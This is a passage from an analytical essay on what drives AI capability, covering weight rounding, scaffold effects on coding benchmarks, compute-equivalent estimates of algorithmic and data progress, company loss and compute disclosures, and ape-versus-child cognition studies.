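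Developers also round weights on purpose to save memory. If a group of weights lies between −1 and 1, eight bits allow 256 evenly spaced values, so rounding changes no weight by more than 0.004. Four bits allow only 16 values, and the error can reach 0.067. Each step of the calculation adds thousands of products, so many of these errors cancel out. Moonshot AI lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8-bit precision, which takes half the memory of 16-bit weights. If a model keeps an ability after this rounding, that ability cannot depend on the exact value of every weight.

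The computer that runs a model's commands can also affect the model's score, even when the chips running the model stay the same. Anthropic tested one Claude model on the same tasks with the same scaffold under six settings for that computer's resources, from strict limits to no limits. Success rates rose as the limits loosened. Under strict limits, a brief jump in memory use could shut down a task that would otherwise have succeeded.

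Extra computing power makes a larger difference when a system uses it to try again. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, and a reliable check can recognise a correct answer, its chance of success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model with a 40% chance of solving a problem per attempt has a 78% chance of solving it at least once in three independent attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave an open model real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing each bug on every attempt, it would have fixed practically all of them in 250. Its chance per attempt must therefore have been close to zero for many bugs, and the extra computation mainly helped with bugs it could already fix occasionally with the same weights.

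Longer attempts do not guarantee success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 642 real programming tasks and found that a typical failed attempt was 1.6 to 2 times as long as a typical successful one. This is probably because models keep working on problems they cannot solve.

### Different scaffolds around the same model

To repair a program, a language model needs a scaffold that runs its commands and gives it the relevant files and error messages. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) reports one model's scores on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The model scored zero with a placeholder scaffold, 24.1% with a simple loop that ran its commands, and 38.0% with the coding scaffold OpenCode.

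A better scaffold can improve results more than a better model. In *StarHarness* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 40.0% on ITBench, a test of IT operations work, with an ordinary scaffold and 75.0% with one that an automated search had developed using GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.5 scored only 50.8% with the ordinary scaffold. The new scaffold raised GPT-5.5 to 78.7% and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini from 33.1% to 79.4%, the highest score of the four models tested. The models' weights could evidently support much better results than the ordinary scaffold produced. But a scaffold developed for one kind of work may also contain knowledge about that work, in which case some of the new ability is in the code.

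The choice between good general-purpose scaffolds usually matters less. Dan and colleagues ran three open models on all 642 tasks with three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did almost equally well with all three, but the weaker Inkling did clearly worse with Pi. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest came from variation between runs. The model and scaffold effects might have been larger on harder tasks, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of these tasks with every scaffold.

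The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested two other models with three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Each model's success rate varied by no more than 8 percentage points across scaffolds, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

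Published scores provide further comparisons, though under less controlled conditions. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results for models and scaffolds on coding tests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) uses a public leaderboard to estimate separate effects for 10 scaffolds and 7 models, but it covers only 20 combinations and cannot distinguish a scaffold's quality from the effort a team put into its entry.

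| Evidence | Same model, different scaffold (percentage points) | Same scaffold, different model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| *StarHarness*, on ITBench | 35.0 for GPT-5.4 | 10.8 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 |
| Dan and colleagues | 0.9 to 7.5, depending on the model | 6.1 to 12.5, depending on the scaffold |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 |
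| *Coding Agents Have Converged* | 37.6 from worst to best | 47.9 from worst to best |

The figures differ so much partly because they depend on which models and scaffolds people compare. Including a poor scaffold makes scaffolds look important because it can lower a good model's score, and including an old model similarly makes models look important. Differences of around ten points between scaffolds are not unusual. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Epoch AI found differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on another coding test.

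In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) took small Qwen models and either froze the weights and searched for a better scaffold, or froze the scaffold and trained the weights. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the two approaches reached about the same score in different ways. With a better scaffold, the share of attempts that found a document containing the answer rose from 27% to 61%. Training the weights raised this share only modestly, but it made the model better at picking out the answer once it had the right document.

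On competition mathematics, the weights mattered far more than the scaffold. The untrained model nearly always ran out of space before it finished a solution. No scaffold could fix this, and the best one scored 0.42%. Training taught the model to write shorter solutions and raised the score to 15.42%. Kim and colleagues then alternated short rounds of training with short searches for a better scaffold, and the best schedule reached 28.33%. This is far more than the sum of the two separate scores, because scaffold changes that had been almost useless began to help once the model had some training. The value of one component depended on the other, as it did with old and new chess engines.

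Stronger models may need less help from a scaffold. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) supports this with a test of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which solved 70.8% of its tasks with the starting scaffold. A search produced ten alternative scaffolds and none did better, but this is a small sample from one search method.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, made the same prediction before testing five models but did not find that pattern. GAIA's questions require steps such as browsing the web and reading files. On the harder questions, the choice among three scaffolds changed accuracy by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, by less for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by only 6 points for GPT-5.5. The 28-point figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting those as failures halves it. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the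 difference.

Small tests can exaggerate these effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold shifted GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks by the equivalent of four tasks, but random variation between runs could account for about two. But a scaffold can still affect which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely the rankings of the same models agree across different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, although the second figure is very uncertain.

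### Removing data about hacking

Testing the effect of particular data means training another version of the model without it, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had traced the model's growing hacking skill to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public release but kept general programming, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

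The company then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the earlier K3 33.3%.

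Removing the data lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the gain since K3. This probably understates the effect, because a score near 100% leaves little room for differences to show. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If every task were equally hard and K3 also had three attempts, the chance of success per attempt would be 54% with the data, 43% without it and 13% for K3. The loss per attempt would then be more than a quarter of the gain.

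Most of the hacking skill remained either way. General programming probably teaches much of what hacking requires, such as understanding unfamiliar code and finding mistakes in it. Moonshot also started from K3's weights, so the model kept whatever hacking ability K3 already had. The improvement over K3 had causes besides data, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a substantial increase in the compute used after pretraining.

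This fits poorly with Hanson's picture of content as separate pieces that people can add or remove. Moonshot could remove the documents and exercises about hacking, but the model's hacking skill also depended on things it had learned for other purposes.

### The same ability in different weights

Distillation can show whether an ability needs the weights that first held it. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave an early demonstration in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A large network for reading handwritten digits made 67 mistakes on 10,000 test images. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned to match the probabilities the large network gave to each digit. These probabilities contain more information than the correct answers, such as that a particular 2 looks a little like a 3.

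Hinton and his colleagues then removed every 3 from the images they used to distil the large network into the small one. After they corrected the small network's tendency to treat 3s as very unlikely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

A system can learn from another with a very different design. DeepMind's chess transformer, for example, learned from Stockfish but plays without search.

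How much a new model learns from an existing one depends on which of the existing model's outputs it is trained on. British and American government institutes found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models at hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If K3 did learn from other models' answers, it would have picked up little about hacking unless those answers covered it. A model trained only on another model's text also gets less information than Hinton's small network did, because the text leaves out the probabilities of the words the other model did not choose.

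Many different sets of parameters can give the same design the same ability. Microgpt has a layer of 64 units, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. Swapping two units along with their weights changes the parameter file but not the names the model generates, apart from tiny rounding effects. The 64 units can be arranged in about 10⁸⁹ orders, so at least that many parameter files produce the same ability. Because the order is arbitrary, units in the same position in two separately trained models may do different jobs, which helps explain why averaging the models' weights usually fails.

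Capability depends on the calculation that the code and weights carry out together, and many sets of weights can produce the same calculation. A model that learns from another still needs enough weights to store what it learns. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, microgpt can store less than 2 kilobytes, however good the model it learns from.

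## How much of past progress came from compute, algorithms and data

To find out why this year's models are better than last year's, researchers collect results from models of different ages and sizes, because tests on a finished model cannot show this. They estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and call the rest algorithmic progress.

They measure this progress by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have had to grow to bring the same benefit. To estimate it, they fit a formula to the results of many models. A simple version is

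*P* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C* + *gt*

- *P* is performance, and *a* is its starting level.
- *C* is training compute, and *b* is the benefit of having ten times more of it.
- *t* is the number of years since the start, and *g* is the yearly improvement at constant compute.

A year of progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(*g*/*b*). If ten times more compute adds 8 points to a test score (*b*) and each year adds 4 (*g*), a year has the same effect as multiplying compute by about 3.2. *g* includes everything other than compute that improved over time, such as cleaner training text and better engineering.

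### Ten years of language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a more detailed formula to hundreds of models. They started from the scaling law for loss and treated a later date as equivalent to a larger model and dataset. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold.

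Compute grew by about seven powers of ten, while algorithms improved by 4.3 powers of ten. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for 62% of the combined gain.

The halving time could be anywhere from 2 to 22 months, which means a yearly gain of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten.

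One difficulty is that later models also tend to use more compute. If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the formula may attribute the effect of one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Whitfill, who argues that correcting for such correlations may reduce the estimated progress about tenfold.

Estimates from other kinds of evidence are close to the same yearly rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month halving time with two of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year, which means halving every six months. *Price of Progress* estimated a gain of about threefold a year from the falling price of AI, after dividing out the fall in hardware prices. It used only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices.

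The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because prices reflect the cost of running a model, while Ho et al. estimated the cost of training one. Distilling a large model into a small one makes each answer cheaper, but it doesn't remove the cost of training the large model.

Benchmark scores and task lengths show the overall pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many tests has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. That length began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

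Both changes came around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Neither measure separates algorithms from compute, and reasoning models rely heavily on both. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute, though it requires far more computation per answer.

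### Rebuilding the total from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions that would account for a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. They removed well-known innovations from small models one at a time and found that most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total, but the measured gain from making all the changes together was only 7.9-fold. Estimates from other research add factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying the measured gain by these factors gives a 76-fold gain, and 22,000 is 290 times as much.

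Most of the missing factor appears when the models get larger. To match the loss a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and at a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating this trend to 2017 training budgets gives a factor of about 77.

This happens because the two designs improve at different rates. After subtracting the loss that no model can remove, suppose the LSTM's loss falls as *aC*⁻ᵖ and the transformer's as *bC*⁻ᑫ, where *q* is larger than *p*. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, the LSTM needs more compute by a factor of

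(*a*/*b*)^(1/*p*) × *C*^(*q*/*p* − 1)

The transformer's advantage grows with scale because *q* is larger than *p*. If they were equal, the exponent of *C* would be zero and the advantage would be the same at every scale. Gundlach and his co-authors estimate that compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year and that efficiency, measured against the LSTM, grows 63% a year as a result. At these rates, each tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about 2.2 times larger.

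The other improvement whose benefit grew with scale was DeepMind's correction of the rule for dividing compute between weights and data. The old rule was nearly right for small models, but its error grew with the compute budget. The table shows the gains at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
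| LSTM to transformer, with the old rule for dividing compute | 352 | 72% |
| Better division between weights and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5. Better data, many small innovations or an error in the extrapolation could explain it.

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights. Training it on 20 tokens per weight takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures are correct only if the trend holds over another five powers of ten in compute. A small error in the LSTM's slope would change the factor of 352 substantially.

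The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Comparisons of optimizers had a similar problem. Researchers long thought plain gradient descent was inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study found that the right settings nearly closed the gap.

### Why progress looks slower at fixed compute

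Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms would have made a fixed budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP perhaps 20 times as effective, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would have delivered about a 32-fold gain over the same period. Algorithms made compute thousands of times as effective for developers whose budgets grew with those of the leading models, although researchers with fixed budgets had access to the same published research.

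The measured rate also depends on what new models are compared with. If a developer uses the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year and only increases the compute, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to an ordinary transformer. Growth in compute can therefore appear as algorithmic progress in a fit to historical data, for the same reason that the credit for progress in chess depended on whether the hardware or the engine changed first.

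This distorts a company's own figures less if it measures often. In an invented example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of the larger budget, it should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. The distortion is modest over one year, but a comparison of today's models with the LSTM spans many years of growing budgets.

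There is also evidence of improvement at small, fixed scales. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from refining the transformer since 2017, and from using Adam instead of plain gradient descent, were each about the same at every size they tested. These gains are small, but they don't depend on a growing budget.

A public competition suggests that much larger gains are possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have raced to train the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million weights) to a set loss on a set dataset. In less than a year, they cut the time from 45 minutes to about three on the same eight chips. Some of the saving came from using the chips more fully rather than doing less arithmetic, and the entrants tuned everything for one model and one target. Progress has also become harder since the early records. Still, a fifteenfold speedup at constant model size is more than tests of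 individual components would suggest.

### Differences between models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked why some models outperform others. They analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Their formula resembles the simple one above but adds a term for each major developer, since some companies may have techniques that others lack.

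In a Shapley decomposition of the variation in scores, training compute explained 32% across all the models and 45% among major developers. Techniques particular to one developer explained 14% to 34%, depending on which models were included, and progress shared by the whole industry explained only 3% to 10%. The rest was variation between individual models that none of these factors explained.

In these data, common progress was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute between the earliest and latest groups of models. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain was roughly 3.5-fold a year, a little faster than the historical estimate. Common progress still accounts for only a small share because a technique that every developer adopts creates no differences between models released at the same time, and because compute varied far more. A model at the 95th percentile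 of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th.

The best models improved mainly through compute. According to Mertens and colleagues, training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. On that scale, 5,000 times more compute adds 2.9, while the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress adds 0.7. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best early model, and 88% of that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best late one.

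OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so these figures rely on an outside estimate, which may be too high. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP by the six-operations rule. If the factor of 5,000 is measured from that model, GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, forty times the 10²⁶ that the largest runs of 2025 had probably only just passed. But even if compute had grown by only a tenth as much, it would still add 2.1 to the log-odds, three times as much as shared progress.

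Algorithms matter more when the goal is to reach a given level of performance with as little compute as possible. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. When small developers are included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Industry-wide progress and company techniques contributed about equally to these reductions. The same data can therefore support the claim that compute drives progress, if the question is about the best model, and the claim that algorithms do, if the question is about the model that needs the least compute to perform adequately.

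Some of the apparent advantage of individual developers may come from compute that was not counted. Microsoft's models performed as if they had about 60 times more compute than those of small developers, compared with 2.3 times for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models, and the calculation counts only the compute used to train the small ones. A company's technique also doesn't explain all the variation in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles even after allowing for developer and release date.

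### Separating data from algorithms

None of these estimates separates the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. Doing so requires an experiment that varies each while holding the other fixed.

Karpathy did this on a small scale in 2022 with one of the earliest practical neural networks, which Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The original training took three days on a workstation, and Karpathy's laptop repeated it in about 90 seconds. He then added newer methods, such as Adam, and separately tried about seven times as many training images. The table shows the share of test images the network got wrong.

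| | 1989 methods | Modern methods |
|---|---|---|
| About 7,300 training images | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| About 50,000 training images | about 3% | about 1.2% |

Modern methods removed around 60% of the errors with either dataset, and the extra images removed about a quarter with either set of methods. The two effects can be separated here, and the methods had the larger one. But the larger dataset only added more images of the same kind, not better ones. One of the modern methods also shifted the training images slightly at random, which is close to creating new data.

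Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of the experiment that Millidge had proposed, using language models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe (an architecture with its optimizer and other settings) and a public dataset of training text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, made up of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a selection from a much larger part of the web. They trained every combination of the seven recipes and seven datasets from scratch.

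Patel and Han could not use loss to compare the results because datasets differ in difficulty. A model trained on simple text can have a low loss and know very little. They therefore used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and six years of better recipes improved them as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

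They found that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent in their effect on test scores. A model that added a fixed effect for the recipe to one for the data explained 88% of the variation. Measured in compute, though, the improvements overlap a great deal. Over six years, better data alone gave a 12-fold gain and a better recipe alone gave a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplied together, these would give 44-fold, but changing both gave only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. If data improves first, it accounts for a factor of 12 and the recipe adds only a factor of 1.25. If the recipe improves first, it accounts for a factor of 3.7 and data adds a factor of about 4. Data contributes more in both orders, but in the second its lead is within the margin of error.

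It is also unclear how far the result extends to large models. Patel and Han think careful selection of text may matter less for them, because a small model has little capacity to spare for poor material, while a large one can learn almost anything useful. They also argue that much of the work on training recipes made very large runs possible by preventing breakdowns that small models never suffer, a benefit that small experiments do not measure.

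The quantity of data should matter more in larger training runs. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, enough for an experiment with 10¹⁹ FLOP, but DeepMind would have had to go through it more than 150 times to train Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. Some evidence from larger runs also suggests that data matters. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of training datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which the best new one, DCLM, reportedly gave a tenfold gain, although most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another.

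The choice of test also affects the result. The Pile, which draws on 22 sources including medical papers, patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The tests consisted of questions in ordinary English, so a model got little benefit from patents or code. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test. The experiment also left out text written by experts and text generated by other models, which Millidge considers the most important kinds of data in recent models.

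Up to 2025, better data was probably a large part, and perhaps most, of what researchers called algorithmic progress. But Millidge thought that algorithms were starting to contribute more. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he points to the Muon optimizer and to larger architectural changes at DeepSeek and Google.

| Estimate | What it compares | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
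| Ho and colleagues | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Exam scores of published models, 2022–2025 | About 3.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing budgets | Experiments extrapolated to each year's compute, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fixed budget | The same, at 10¹⁶ FLOP throughout | About 1.35-fold |
| Patel and Han | Old and new recipes and data, retrained with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57-fold |

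The lower rates come from small, fixed budgets, and the higher ones from models whose developers spent more every year. We would expect this difference if some of the most important improvements become more valuable with scale.

### What OpenAI's loss figures show

All these estimates rely on published models, and leading companies publish little about how they train theirs. In November 2026 OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, beginning with GPT-3.5. It had measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it kept out of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledges that the release gives competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

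*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. For comparison, DeepMind's formula predicted a fall of 0.053 from ten times Chinchilla's compute, though the formula describes ordinary text rather than code.

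Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came only from training done after pretraining.

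Progress on benchmarks sped up during that time. Better pretraining, whether through compute, algorithms or data, therefore cannot have been the main source of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. This doesn't clearly show that algorithms were the main source, because OpenAI also greatly increased the compute it used for reinforcement learning.

The faster fall since February 2026 has at least two possible explanations. OpenAI's researchers may now be finding improvements much faster, perhaps with help from AI, or they may have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied a backlog of research and compute it had been unable to use all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research.

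The fall averages roughly 0.05 a year over the whole period since late 2022, about twice the early rate rather than seven times. If the catching-up explanation is right, the steep part should level off once the backlog is used up. Another year or two of steep decline would be hard to explain that way.

Part of the change could also be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz notes that the held-out sample was small and that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which may affect loss per token. He doubts this explains the overall shape.

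Two broader measures of capability show no matching break in 2026. METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a given fall in loss may not always bring the same gain in ability.

### What Anthropic has revealed about compute

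On 4 December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10²⁶ figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

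GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, so these newer and far more capable models used less than five times as much. Growth of 4.1-fold a year would have multiplied their compute by nearly 70 in three years. Training compute alone is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between GPT-4 and a leading Claude model.

This seems to contradict Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explains most progress at the frontier. But their data end in March 2025, their best model was the unusually large GPT-4.5, and they measured performance on a single exam. Kaplan's statement casts the most doubt on their use of outside compute estimates, since estimates that are too high for the leading models make compute look more important than it was.

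Anthropic's account also has gaps. It covers only "most" of the models, and one reader, Vladimir Nesov, suggested that the largest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. If so, scale could still account for a good deal of the strongest models' capability. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors but says it has no access to their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Claude may therefore not be representative of the industry.

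A limit on final training runs also leaves out the compute that researchers use to find better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the compute available for experiments speeds up software progress by 37%, even if the number of researchers and the size of the final training run stay the same. The exponents are assumptions, but the formula shows how a company could truthfully credit its progress to algorithms even though it needed far more chips to discover them.

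A curve of loss over time does not show how much of each fall came from a larger training run, better algorithms or better data, and neither company has released the information needed to work this out. Davidson wants companies to publish how well their new algorithms perform with the previous year's compute, and how much compute the old algorithms would need to match the new ones. A further test with the previous year's data would separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

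Anthropic let METR see much more of its internal evidence in October 2026. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. This suggests that other developers were held back by more than a lack of chips.

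## What human evolution and culture show

The rise of human technology is the closest natural parallel to the rise of AI, and researchers have a similar disagreement about the source of human technology. Human brains are about three times as large as those of the other great apes. Humans' advantage over them could come from the extra brain tissue, from a better inherited design or, as Hanson argued against Yudkowsky, from the ability to accumulate culture.

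A person can get a technique in three ways. One is genetic inheritance, which gives newborns the ability to suck. Another is cultural inheritance, or learning from other people, which is how people learn to read. The third is individual learning, or trial and error, as when a toddler works out how to open a cupboard. Many techniques need all three. An archer inherits hands that can grip a bow, learns from others how to make a bow, and improves her aim by practising. Researchers study how much each contributes by comparing species, or groups of people, that differ in one of the three.

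### Apes and small children on the same tests

For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution an adult had demonstrated. If humans just have more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. If humans have a special talent for learning from others, children too young for school should have been ahead mainly on the social tasks.

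| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using a noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

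The averages fit the second prediction very well, but they depend heavily on one task. The task of copying a solution had only three trials but made up a third of the social score. Without it, the children would average about 69% and the chimpanzees 49%, so the gap would shrink from 38 points to 20. The children also did better on three of the four tasks about physical causes. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

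The children had been talking for about a year, so culture could already have affected them. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that this kind of comparison cannot separate evolution from upbringing. The children lived with families who pointed at things every day, while the apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre. The two groups also differed in age, recruitment and testing procedure. In an earlier experiment on pointing, the only two apes raised in a human cultural setting did about as well as the children.

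Herrmann and colleagues checked whether the apes were uncomfortable with the tests. The apes were bolder than the children, and boldness did not predict social scores in any species. This addresses the concern about discomfort but not the one about upbringing. *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* reports large differences in joint attention and cooperation even between two groups of chimpanzees that people had raised in nurseries.

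Studies of other animals complicate the link between brain size and cognitive ability. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave 18 macaques and baboons the same tests as apes and got broadly similar results, although the monkeys' brains are much smaller. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports the same pattern in birds. Either brain size matters less than people assume, or these tests miss much of what a larger brain can do.

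### How techniques improve as people pass them on

Even if children are born better at copying, copying alone adds nothing new. A 2019 experiment in Lille tested whether a technique can improve as people pass it on without any of them understanding it. Researchers gave French university students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Moving the weights closer to the axle makes the wheel easier to spin, and placing them unevenly can give it a better start.

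The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and then the next student in the chain saw the last two designs and their speeds. Average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour on the first student's last attempt to 145.7 on the fifth student's. The maximum was about 154, so the chains achieved more than two thirds of the possible improvement. After their attempts, students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The average score was 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the last.

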